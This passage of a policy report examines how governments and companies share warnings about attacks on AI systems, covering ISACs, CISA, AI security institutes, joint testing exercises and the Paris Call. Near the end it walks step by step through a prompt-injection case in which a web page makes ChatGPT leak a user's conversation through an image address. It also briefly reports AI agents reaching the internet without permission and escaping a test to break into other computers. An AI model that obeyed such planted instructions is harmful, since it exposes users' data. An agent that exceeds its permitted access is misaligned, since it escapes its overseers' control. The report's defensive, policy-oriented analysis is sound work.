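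The Forum also argues that lawmakers should keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory incident reports. A competitor's warning might lead a developer to search its logs and discover an old breach. The discovery may start a legal deadline for reporting the breach, so the developer's lawyers might prefer not to receive such warnings. The Forum's members would benefit from narrower reporting duties, but the problem is real. It would be smaller if regulators were more lenient with companies that search their logs promptly.

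CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* is open to far more organisations, and a bank could use it as easily as a developer. It tells companies what to send the agency after an attack on an AI system and how the agency will analyse and pass on the information. But its legal protection comes from the 2015 Sharing Act, which keeps expiring and may not cover every attack on AI. The scheme also depends on an agency that has lost many of its staff and, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, was trying to fill its "depleted ranks" in February 2026. There seems to be no public count of the reports companies have sent under the playbook.

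MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, started its incident-sharing exchange with more than a dozen partners, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the financial ISAC. Organisations that submit an incident can be considered for membership, and members receive anonymised reports from others. This encourages companies to contribute, but it puts a small hospital that has never detected an attack at a disadvantage, because it has no incident to submit.

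### A council without its legal shield

Companies and officials also need to discuss threats in general. The Department of Homeland Security had an advisory council for this purpose but abolished it in March 2025. Fifteen months later, the department set up a successor called ANCHOR-CI, which is short for Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure.

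The new body could suit AI better in some ways. While it was being prepared, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said the old council, which dated from 2006, had never explicitly focused on cybersecurity. The replacement would allow working groups on particular topics and include operators that had no clear place before. This could benefit AI developers, since AI is not an official infrastructure sector.

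Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the new charter omits the liability protections that companies valued most. Under those protections, executives had felt able to discuss incidents in a group without antitrust or regulatory consequences. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, says the government must deal with the legal risks that keep companies from talking.

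The old council's formal privilege was an exemption from federal open-meetings rules, a much weaker protection than immunity from lawsuits, so its members may have felt safer than they were. That feeling still affected what they said, as oil and gas leaders showed when they withheld their findings after the council closed. The 2015 Sharing Act can protect a company that sends a list of network addresses, but it is less suited to long discussions of an industry's weak defences.

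### The AI-ISAC and the clearinghouse

The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. In February 2026, seven months after the White House proposed it, Andersen told reporters that a draft memo was still circulating among agencies and that there was no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that officials were considering several options and had not decided how much government or industry should lead. The centre does not seem to have launched since.

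Andersen wanted to avoid duplicating private schemes and to design the centre well enough that the industry would not later set up "a separate, parallel group". In August, while the memo circulated, the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that includes Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

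On 14 July the White House also announced a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws with AI, according to Law360's *White House Unveils New AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. Developers and providers of essential services tell each other about the flaws they find to avoid duplicating work. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that developers of open-source models take part, though Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, did not say which ones.

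The president ordered the clearinghouse in June, and it was announced in July. By then, the AI-ISAC had been a proposal for at least half a year. The clearinghouse's job is also easier, because a software flaw usually has an owner who can repair it and the 2015 Sharing Act expressly allows companies to share information about security vulnerabilities.

But the clearinghouse deals mainly with flaws that AI finds, not with attacks on AI. A developer who finds a bug in an image-processing library would naturally report it there. The sentence that hijacks the bank's assistant exploits the way language models read text, which no software owner can simply fix. The clearinghouse does not replace an AI-ISAC unless it accepts such cases.

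### Centres in other countries

None of the American channels is an obvious choice for the German bank, but it could join the financial ISAC that its American competitors use, which accepts foreign members, or a European group in which banks have met national response teams and police since 2008. In 2013 Britain opened an exchange for companies in all industries, and Canada has a similar non-profit body. A cross-industry exchange suits AI better than a single-sector ISAC because one warning can reach banks and hospitals together. But these bodies deal with cybersecurity in general and were not designed around the companies that develop AI models.

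The Kenyan hospital could join Health-ISAC, which also has members in many countries, if it can afford the fee and has someone to read the warnings.

### A new centre or the existing ones?

IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that the government does not need to create an AI-ISAC. The IT-ISAC, which serves technology companies, regards AI as one of many tools that attackers use, like phishing and malware, which have no ISACs of their own. Part of an ISAC's value is that its analysts look at all threats together and tell members which ones matter most. The IT-ISAC already has forums on AI threats. The government can already send its intelligence to existing centres, and each centre knows how an attack would affect its own industry.

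In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee much the same in June. He wants policymakers to make sure existing channels can handle information about frontier models, because building on trusted relationships is faster than starting new institutions. He also asked for clear guidance on antitrust and export controls, and on when information companies volunteer to the government could become public. Both he and the IT-ISAC speak for organisations that a new centre might compete with.

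The IT-ISAC's argument works well for attacks made with AI. A bank's ISAC knows how to handle a phishing email even if a chatbot wrote it. The argument is weaker for attacks on AI, such as data poisoning or prompt injection, because the techniques are new and most of the people who understand them work for a few developers. An industry ISAC could pass on a warning about a poisoned dataset, but its analysts probably couldn't confirm that the data had damaged a model.

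Banerjee and Aarne want a new centre, modelled partly on the financial ISAC and on a programme that shares threat information with defence contractors. Its members would be five frontier developers, four operators of large data centres and four parts of the government: the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, CISA and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. The list leaves out the banks and hospitals that use the models, although Banerjee and Aarne criticise the White House plan for leaving out developers. Members could warn each other about a campaign to poison training data, but might not hear about a prompt injection that shows up only in customers' logs.

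They also say the Department of Homeland Security must create a safe harbour for sharing information about attacks such as data poisoning, because existing antitrust protection does not clearly cover such sharing. The department could state that it does not consider this information commercially sensitive, which might reassure companies. However, the department cannot exempt companies from antitrust law without authority from Congress, so a new centre would initially face the same legal uncertainty as the existing ones.

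Both sides are partly right, and a small central team could meet most of their concerns. It would test new attacks on several developers' models and send the results to the existing ISACs, which lack this expertise but already have contact details for banks and hospitals. It would also cost less than a full new organisation, an idea that scored poorly on cost-effectiveness in the expert survey by Gekker and colleagues. The team would still depend on developers letting it test their models, and organisations outside the ISACs would not receive the results.

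### A fusion centre for the most dangerous misuse

Hersman proposes an "AI threat fusion center" for a different problem. A fusion centre combines information from several organisations so that analysts can see connections that no single organisation would see. The United States opened dozens of these centres after the September 2001 attacks.

Hersman argues that channels built for cybersecurity won't work for biological weapons and other highly sensitive misuse. Biological attacks are much rarer than cyberattacks, and agencies and AI companies have no established channel for discussing them or the secret intelligence about them. Meanwhile, AI models keep improving, and Hersman cites a benchmark on which they had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists by 2025. Hersman notes that the benchmark measures knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon.

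A developer might notice that a user has spent several weeks asking for help with a dangerous virus, but know nothing else about that person. An agency might know that the same person has tried to buy laboratory equipment. Either fact alone could have an innocent explanation. An ordinary information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) would be a bad place to combine them, because a suspicion about a named individual should not go to hundreds of companies.

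The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has also proposed a federal "fusion point" for information about AI risk, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology has suggested that agencies share intelligence with frontier developers. This agreement shows that many in Washington's policy community recognise the gap, though none of these groups has tested a solution.

The record of the earlier fusion centres is a reason for caution. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee examined 610 draft intelligence reports that the centres had filed over 13 months. Officials had cancelled nearly a third of them, often because they contained nothing useful or might have broken privacy rules. An AI fusion centre would also be tempted to report curious but harmless people, because real biological plots are so rare and chat logs contain so many strange questions. It would need strict rules on when a developer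 may name a user, and someone independent to review cases in which no threat was found.

AI developers could share information about terrorist misuse through a separate body similar to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. The forum's members share hashes of terrorist images and videos, so when one platform removes a video, the others can find their own copies. Hashes work poorly for prompts, so AI developers could instead share accounts, network addresses and descriptions of what users were trying to do.

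Such a channel would have a narrow purpose, which would make it easier to justify to privacy authorities, and it could include developers from many countries. But governments disagree about who is a terrorist, and some use the word for peaceful opponents. Developers also rarely know a user's motive. A question about explosives may come from a student, a criminal or a terrorist, and by the time the motive is clear, the case probably belongs with the police. American law already lets communications providers disclose a user's messages to the government in an emergency that threatens someone's life. The channel would therefore be most useful for spotting groups that move between services after one developer bans them.

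### Who does what in Washington

By late 2026 the federal work was spread across these offices:

- The Department of Homeland Security runs ANCHOR-CI. Its agency CISA has the AI playbook and the automated system for sharing indicators, and is preparing the rule on mandatory incident reports.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce, tests models and has voluntary arrangements with many frontier developers.
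- The Treasury, the Department of Defense, the NSA and the national cyber director received the order to set up the clearinghouse.
- A White House task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups.

An American bank that found the hidden sentence could reasonably send it to CISA, the Treasury or the clearinghouse, and might not know whether to send it to the task force too. The clearinghouse order shows how far CISA has moved from the centre of this work, since it did not name CISA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security.

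CISA is also absent from the task force's public plans. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported this the day after President Trump announced the group on 4 October. Four weeks later CISA was still absent, and *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' view that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA may be helping in private, but operators need to know whom to call, and for years CISA filled that role.

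On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks made with AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), based on a Reuters story. Many of these organisations will also have to report serious incidents to CISA once its rule takes effect. They may have to describe the same attack twice unless the two schemes use the same form.

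CISA has also had less access to the models. Axios (2026) reported that the NSA and Commerce's testing institute could use Anthropic's Mythos Preview while the White House was still negotiating over it, but CISA could not. CISA's analysts would have found it harder to advise hospitals and water companies about a model they had never tried.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had asked for better assessments of AI risks in each infrastructure sector. In July 2026, CISA's work on these assessments was on hold until the administration finished reviewing a 2024 presidential memorandum on infrastructure security. GAO gives 31 March 2027 as the expected completion date.

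Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, wants to give CISA a clear mandate. Its August 2026 report proposes making AI a critical infrastructure sector, alongside the existing 16, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. The sector would include models, their weights, data centres and specialised chips. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) explains that the designation would bring tailored threat intelligence and help after incidents, often for free. CISA already manages eight sectors, and the report's co-author Jessica Maksimov says the agency's experience with problems that cross industries makes it the best choice.

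Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects at least the frontier models to gain this status eventually, but predicts that agencies will fight over who leads. Commerce and the Treasury have both become more active in AI. The designation would give developers one official contact, so they could find the right office faster. It would do less for a bank that uses AI, because the bank already belongs to another sector with a different lead agency.

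The Multi-State ISAC, the sharing centre for state and local governments, offered free membership until its federal funding ended on 30 September 2025, and now charges fees. The governments that most need its warnings often have the least money, and many have fewer than five dedicated security staff, as SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) notes. The Center for Internet Security, which runs the Multi-State ISAC, is now testing whether OpenAI's technology can help such governments find weaknesses and decide which to repair first. This could make up for some of the missing staff, but it can't replace warnings from other members, because a model that examines one city's network has no information about recent attacks on other cities.

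GAO returned to the subject in November 2026 with *AI and Cybersecurity*. For the report, it reviewed literature and agency documents, interviewed officials, academics and companies, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. Multiple experts named fragmented regulation and insufficient data sharing as key challenges. The report sets out 16 policy options, including better sharing of threat information and more consistent cybersecurity requirements.

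It also describes an attacker who, in June 2026, used several AI agents to look for new techniques in published security research and test malicious code against different security products. Each vendor could see only the tests against its own products, so the vendors would have had good reason to share what they saw.

The experts' view supports what Gekker and colleagues heard from AI security specialists, but the experts were answering a slightly different question. GAO asked more about the difficulties defenders face when they use AI to protect ordinary systems than about attacks on the AI itself. Its report also presents options for Congress, agencies and companies to choose from, so it leaves open which agency should run a sharing centre for AI.

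## Agreements and joint work between governments

An American sharing centre could warn banks in New York about the hidden sentence within hours while the German and Kenyan authorities remained unaware of it. Knowledge can pass from one government to another by four main routes. The speeds in this table are approximate.

| Route | What governments exchange | Speed | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|---|
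| Joint technical guidance | General defensive advice | Months | Anyone can read it, but few countries help to write it |
| National response teams | Indicators, software flaws, requests for help | Hours to days | Countries whose team is understaffed or distrusted |
| AI security institutes | Test methods and some results | Weeks to months | Countries without an institute |
| Declarations | Promises of later cooperation | Years, if a working system follows | Countries that don't sign |

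### Advice that crossed borders

In May 2025 the NSA's AI security centre published guidance on protecting the data that organisations use to train and run AI systems. According to HSToday's *NSA’s AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices*, CISA, the FBI and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued it jointly with the NSA. They advise organisations to check digital signatures on trusted versions of data, record where data came from and use trusted infrastructure. The guidance covers risks in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, a gradual change in the data that can make a model less accurate without any attacker.

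In this case, governments did share defensive methods across borders. A German developer that never receives the secret British warning about poisoned code repositories can still follow the joint advice. If it keeps a record of where each training file came from, it can also find and remove the poisoned files when the repositories' names become public months later.

Canada, the fifth member of the Five Eyes, did not join in issuing this guidance, but it is public, so Canadian companies can still read it. Earlier, in November 2023, agencies from 18 countries, including Chile, Nigeria and Singapore, endorsed British and American guidelines on building secure AI systems. These endorsements do not show how many developers follow the advice.

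Governments can share general advice more easily than live indicators. It doesn't identify a victim or a secret source, and it contains no personal data. It stays useful long enough for four governments to spend months agreeing on the wording. They can also publish it, so nobody has to decide which foreign companies to trust. A network address used in this morning's attack has none of these advantages. But the German bank needs the specific warning to know which sentence to search for.

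### National response teams

Countries exchange live indicators mostly through their national incident response teams, which take reports, help victims and contact their counterparts abroad. If the server that received the German bank's documents is in Kenya, the German team can ask the Kenyan team to contact the company that hosts it. Hundreds of teams from more than 100 countries belong to FIRST, the association that maintains the traffic-light labels. EU teams also have their own network under NIS2.

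The best existing route to the Kenyan hospital is probably for the American developer to tell CISA, which would tell Kenya's national team, which would tell hospitals. This could take a day if everyone recognised the warning as urgent. But neither the developer nor CISA has a general duty to pass it on, and the Kenyan team may have nobody who can test whether the sentence works on the hospital's assistant.

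Politics can also interrupt these contacts. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls, and its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. Defenders in those countries then had to rely on informal contacts or other regional groups.

### The network of AI security institutes

AI security institutes can test whether an attack works on a model, which most response teams cannot do. The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and exchange information and staff. That November they published results of "separate but complementary tests" they had run on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The American institute tried publicly known jailbreaks and got past the model's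 safeguards in most cases. Other governments could read these results only after the model had been on the market for several weeks.

Such an agreement doesn't oblige developers to give both institutes access, and the UK's institute later went without early access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

On 21 November 2024, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The network's mission statement (2024) lists four priorities: research, testing, common guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Members may share results from their national tests "as appropriate", so each decides what to withhold.

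The network has since narrowed its public mandate. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, coordinated by the UK, as UKTN reported in *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). The American institute had already dropped "safety" from its name that June, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In February 2026 the centre's parent organisation, NIST (2026), announced that the centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The focus on measurement may have made it easier for the Americans to stay, but it also moved the network further from exchanging warnings.

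The ten members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It explains how outside evaluators should choose, run and debug tests that software can score. It excludes red teaming and tests of safeguards, which matter most for adversarial risk, though the members may cover them later.

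### Can one institute reproduce another's results?

A British finding that an attack works is useful to Japan only if the Japanese institute would get the same result. The network has published three joint exercises relevant to whether different institutes get the same results.

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, knowledge in 14 languages |
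| February 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages, with over 6,000 translated prompts |
| July 2025 | Singapore (leaks and fraud), UK (hacking) | A mix of open and closed models | About 1,500 tasks for agents in nine languages, plus 119 hacking exercises |

In a pilot described by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), institutes from Singapore, the UK and the US gave the same model the same mathematics problems, but its scores differed by more than five percentage points. The teams shared their code and output logs to find out why. They had set different limits on how long the model could reason, and their software extracted its answers differently. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, compared with 94.8 for the UK and 96.4 for the US.

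For the reading comprehension test, the institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 with the US instructions, 77.5 with Singapore's and 73.3 with the UK's. No result was wrong, but a government that saw only one could have misjudged the model by almost ten points.

The second exercise more closely resembled real attacks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 699 English prompts, including 251 jailbreaks or prompt injections. The institutes had the prompts translated into nine other languages. Singapore ran the tests, and native speakers in each institute checked the answers. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in the other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks.

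Australia and Japan independently reran the tests in Mandarin and Japanese, on slightly different computing set-ups. The report's headline findings don't include how closely those reruns matched Singapore's results. Most results come from a single run. The testers put the system's instructions and the attacker's text into one message. Many products keep the two separate, so the jailbreak results may not apply to them.

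The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which are harder to score because they take many steps. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that the two models' highest rates of safe behaviour in any language were about 57 and 35 percent. In the earlier exercise, which tested conversations, the highest rates were about 99 percent. The models and tasks were different, so the comparison is only a rough sign that agents are harder to secure. The institutes also used two other models as judges, which disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 and 28 percent of cases. Two institutes that relied on different judges could therefore reach different conclusions about the same behaviour.

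For the hacking exercises, the British, Australian and EU teams first agreed on a common set-up. They gave each agent ten attempts at every task. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the full report, found that in one test set of 79 tasks, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so on 39.

The same problem would affect warnings about attacks. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, an institute that tries it five times has a 59 percent chance of seeing no successes (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). It might then dismiss a correct warning from abroad. Warnings should therefore include the number of attempts as well as the number of successes.

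Details can also change when someone summarises a test. In the full report, the model labelled E got worse when testers made its output more random, while F hardly changed. UK AISI reverses the two in its summary. A mistake like this does little harm when the models are anonymous, but in a real warning it could send the repair team to the wrong product.

These exercises suggest that institutes can reconcile their results if they share code, settings and logs. To do this for a jailbreak, they would also have to share the exact prompts, which they have the strongest reason to keep secret. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes an essay in which Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive material such as insights into jailbreaks. That is sensible for publication, but institutes that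 want to verify each other's warnings will also need a confidential channel.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no published network exercise after July 2025. Some of the work has continued between pairs of institutes. In June 2026 Singapore and South Korea published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, which follows up a problem seen in the third exercise. They tested whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival. Two institutes can agree on a design faster than ten can, but the other eight have to wait for the report.

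### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

On 9 November 2026 President Macron hosted a meeting of governments and AI companies that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories commit to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They call rapid alert systems essential and want them to build on existing arrangements for cyber incidents.

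The details are much weaker. The declaration sets no deadline for an alert and names nobody to receive it, so a government that learned of the hidden sentence today could keep it to itself for a month without clearly breaking its promise. The signatories also recognise only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

The declaration covers more kinds of events than most reporting laws. It mentions serious cyber incidents, incidents in which people lose control of an AI system, and "material precursor signals of serious harm". OpenAI's discovery in May 2026 that an agent was reaching the internet without permission would arguably have been such a signal. The signatories also promise to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. They plan a public repository that could include red-teaming protocols and stress-test results, which would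 help other defenders even without an alert system.

The first list of endorsers, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also had ten companies, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The declaration stayed open for new endorsements, and the Dutch government's list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK.

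*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. The American Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, so the US government at least heard the proposals. Germany and Kenya aren't on either list. The declaration therefore doesn't promise to alert the governments of the bank and the hospital, even if OpenAI or Microsoft discovers the attack.

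CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the declaration lacks enforcement power. That criticism is fair, although companies and governments may not have been able to agree on anything stricter at short notice. The signatories could make the declaration useful without a treaty by naming a contact point in each country and agreeing on a first deadline.

### Two other proposals

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The UN includes Kenya, China and the US, so a framework agreed there could cover countries that the Paris Call leaves out. However, governments that want very different things would have to agree to it.

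*AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* explains why that is hard. In a UN working group on cybersecurity, the EU and several developing countries wanted to prioritise new threats from AI, while the US and Israel opposed discussing them in depth. The UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance can advise governments but cannot enforce anything. States agreed on norms for their behaviour in cyberspace about a decade ago, and progress since then has been very slow. One year therefore looks optimistic for a framework with real oversight, but it might be enough for a directory of contacts.

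More than 100 states have named officials in a UN directory of contact points for cyber incidents, which opened in 2024. Adding officials who can handle attacks on AI would be much easier than creating a new institution.

The Paris Peace Forum, a non-profit that organises meetings on international problems, had recommended this general approach in February 2025. In *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025) argue that governments should first check whether existing cybersecurity rules and channels can deal with a new AI threat, and build new ones only where they cannot. They reason that AI makes attacks faster and more frequent but does not change their basic nature, at least in the short term. They also want clear guidelines and platforms for reporting attacks.

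The report is about attacks made with AI, and its argument suits those better than attacks on AI, as does the IT-ISAC's case for using existing centres. Several security companies contributed to the report, and three of the companies that funded the forum's work sell cybersecurity products. These companies have an interest in keeping the existing channels central, though the speed of those channels is a good reason to do so.

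### Could rival states share a few warnings?

The Chinese and American governments, like their companies, could exchange attackers' addresses without revealing much. They could also tell each other when AI agents have escaped a test and are attacking foreign computers by accident. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Chinese officials might have suspected an American government operation, and a quick message could have prevented retaliation.

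In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that the United States and China should each respond promptly to requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and they planned a hotline. Officials from both countries held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That September, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice proposed that national AI safety authorities agree on incident reporting and emergency plans, but their proposal did not commit either government.

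Other fields offer several precedents, though none fits exactly.

In April 1986 the Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl accident only after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires immediate notice of any nuclear accident that could spread harmful radiation across borders, and Cold War rivals joined it. Such accidents are hard to hide because neighbours can measure the radiation, but a state can hide a stolen model or a poisoned dataset for years, so it has less reason to report one. A precise report on a jailbreak might also help a reader carry out the same attack, whereas a nuclear accident report doesn't help a reader cause another accident.

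Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak as a possible international emergency. An AI alert system would need something similar. But honest reporting can harm a country's economy. When South Africa announced the omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other countries banned flights from the region within days. A country that reported a successful attack on its AI systems could similarly lose customers. Unlike viruses, AI systems also belong to companies, which may treat information about them as trade secrets.

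Rival countries already use the same list of software flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, which gives each publicly known flaw a number so that defenders everywhere know they are discussing the same one. MITRE runs the list with US government funding, and Chinese companies such as Huawei and Alibaba can assign numbers to flaws in their own products. The list works because most entries concern a particular product whose maker can fix the flaw. Some prompt injections that affect one company's assistant have received numbers, but a technique that works on models from five companies doesn't fit the list well because there is no single product to name. The list also depends on one government, whose contract with MITRE almost lapsed in April 2025.

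The closest precedent may be a June 2013 agreement between the US and Russia. Their national response teams were to exchange technical information about malicious software, and officials could ask about suspicious incidents through a communications link built to prevent nuclear war. Relations collapsed after Russia annexed Crimea the following year, and most of the cooperation stopped. But the Obama administration still used the link in 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election.

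This history suggests that an emergency channel can survive a political crisis better than routine exchange. It also shows that such a channel would have limits for AI, because a government could attack deliberately and then report an accident, and the recipient would have trouble telling the difference. The channel could still reduce the danger of a mistaken response if the sender supplied information the recipient could check, such as the addresses its agents were using.

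### Countries without an AI security institute

Counting all 27 EU states, the network represents 35 countries, so 158 of the UN's 193 members are not represented. Some of these, including China and India, have set up their own institutes, but most have not. Many of the same countries are also absent from wider AI diplomacy. Rice and Lindsey Curtet cite a UN review of seven AI initiatives outside the UN, which found that 118 countries had joined none.

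Membership alone does not let an institute check other countries' results. Adan and colleagues coded what each member did in the three joint exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. They found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any exercise. Kenya's role grew from reviewing and analysing answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise to also writing new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation in the third. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring tools. Canada is rich, so money alone doesn't explain the division of work, and the documents can't show whether either country wanted a different role.

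Automated scoring in the third exercise was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so an automated monitor built in Singapore or London might miss an attack in Kiswahili on the Kenyan hospital's assistant. Kenyan reviewers would be more likely to notice the attack and could then warn others, but they would need access to the model to check how often it worked.

Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise should get direct access to the models and lead at least part of the work. That seems reasonable for open models, which an institute can run itself if it has the computers. Developers of closed models will be more reluctant, since each additional institute increases the risk that test results will leak.

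Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented computing equipment of its own. A country with neither staff nor equipment could start smaller by asking its national response team to handle AI attacks and giving foreign institutes a contact there. Neighbouring countries could also share a testing team that knows their languages. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to identify the decision a test should inform, then begin with a quick, cheap test. The hospital's supplier, for example, could try a reported sentence 30 times on its own assistant before deciding whether to switch the assistant off.

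## Common vocabulary, training and exchange of staff

A warning that reaches the Kenyan hospital legally and on time is useful only if someone there can understand and act on it. Suppose it describes "indirect prompt injection with exfiltration through rendered images". A specialist would check whether the hospital's assistant can load images from outside servers. The hospital's only IT administrator may not know these terms, and the assistant may not keep searchable logs.

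Companies with many specialists also miss warnings. Many chatbots can load and display images from web addresses. In April 2023 the researcher Roman Samoilenko showed how to make ChatGPT add a user's chat data to such an address, so that whoever runs the image server receives the data when the image loads. Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about AI, publicised the attack that month in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* and later added that OpenAI had begun to mitigate it in December. He has since listed the same flaw in Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and GitHub Copilot Chat. GitHub made a simple repair by stopping the assistant from loading images from untrusted domains.

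The warning was on a public blog, and no law prevented those companies from reading it. Some may have missed it, failed to see that it applied to their product, or considered the risk too small to delay a launch. A common name for the flaw would have helped most where companies failed to see that the warning applied to them, because a developer could have looked up the name and tested for the flaw.

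### One attack in three catalogues

ATLAS, which MITRE maintains, is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. PromptRiskDB's *ChatGPT Conversation Exfiltration* reproduces one of its case studies, a variant of the image attack that the security blog Embrace the Red demonstrated:

1. The attacker writes a prompt that tells ChatGPT to include an image in its answers, with the user's conversation in the image's address. The attacker puts this prompt on a public website.
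2. A user asks a question that makes ChatGPT fetch the page through WebPilot, a plugin for reading websites.
3. ChatGPT follows the prompt and writes the image's address, with the chat history inside it.
4. The user's screen loads the image automatically, which sends the conversation to the attacker's server.

The prompt can also make ChatGPT use plugins unrelated to the user's question. The researcher got ChatGPT to call one from the travel company Expedia.

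The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues also covers this kind of attack, as does OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. OWASP is a non-profit that writes security guidance for software developers.

| Catalogue | Label | What it records | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection; AML.T0077, response rendering | The order of the steps, the product and the attacker's aim at each step | How often the attack works |
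| NIST | NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection; NISTAML.036, leaking information from user interactions | The attacker's goals and capabilities, and the limits of known defences | Records of individual incidents |
| OWASP | LLM01, prompt injection | A short example and practical advice for developers | Separate codes for direct and indirect attacks |

ATLAS would be most useful to a bank that wants to reconstruct an incident. NIST's taxonomy suits someone who has to write a precise security requirement. Its 2025 edition has a new index, which Vassilev says makes it easier to refer to particular attacks and defences and to design university courses. OWASP's list is the easiest to use for a developer who has an afternoon to check a product.

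The catalogues classify attacks differently. NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack by the user and treats attacks planted by a third party separately, while OWASP describes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. If one company counts prompt injections by OWASP's definition and another excludes jailbreaks, their figures aren't comparable. Lu (2026), in *Updating HiddenLayer's APE Taxonomy*, complains that "prompt injection" has come to describe an attack's delivery, technique, intent and impact all at once. The complaint is fair, although HiddenLayer sells AI security products and promotes its own vocabulary.

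A label also helps more if it leads to a defence. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, infers which ones are relevant to an attack from the files, messages and other digital objects involved. Its entry for indirect prompt injection, *Indirect*, lists no such objects yet and asks readers to contribute some. NIST does list defences, such as training models to trust some instructions more than others, but warns that none gives full protection. It advises designers to assume that an injection can succeed and to limit the damage, for example by using several models with different permissions. The hospital could follow that advice without understanding the attack in detail, provided its contract lets it change what the assistant may do.

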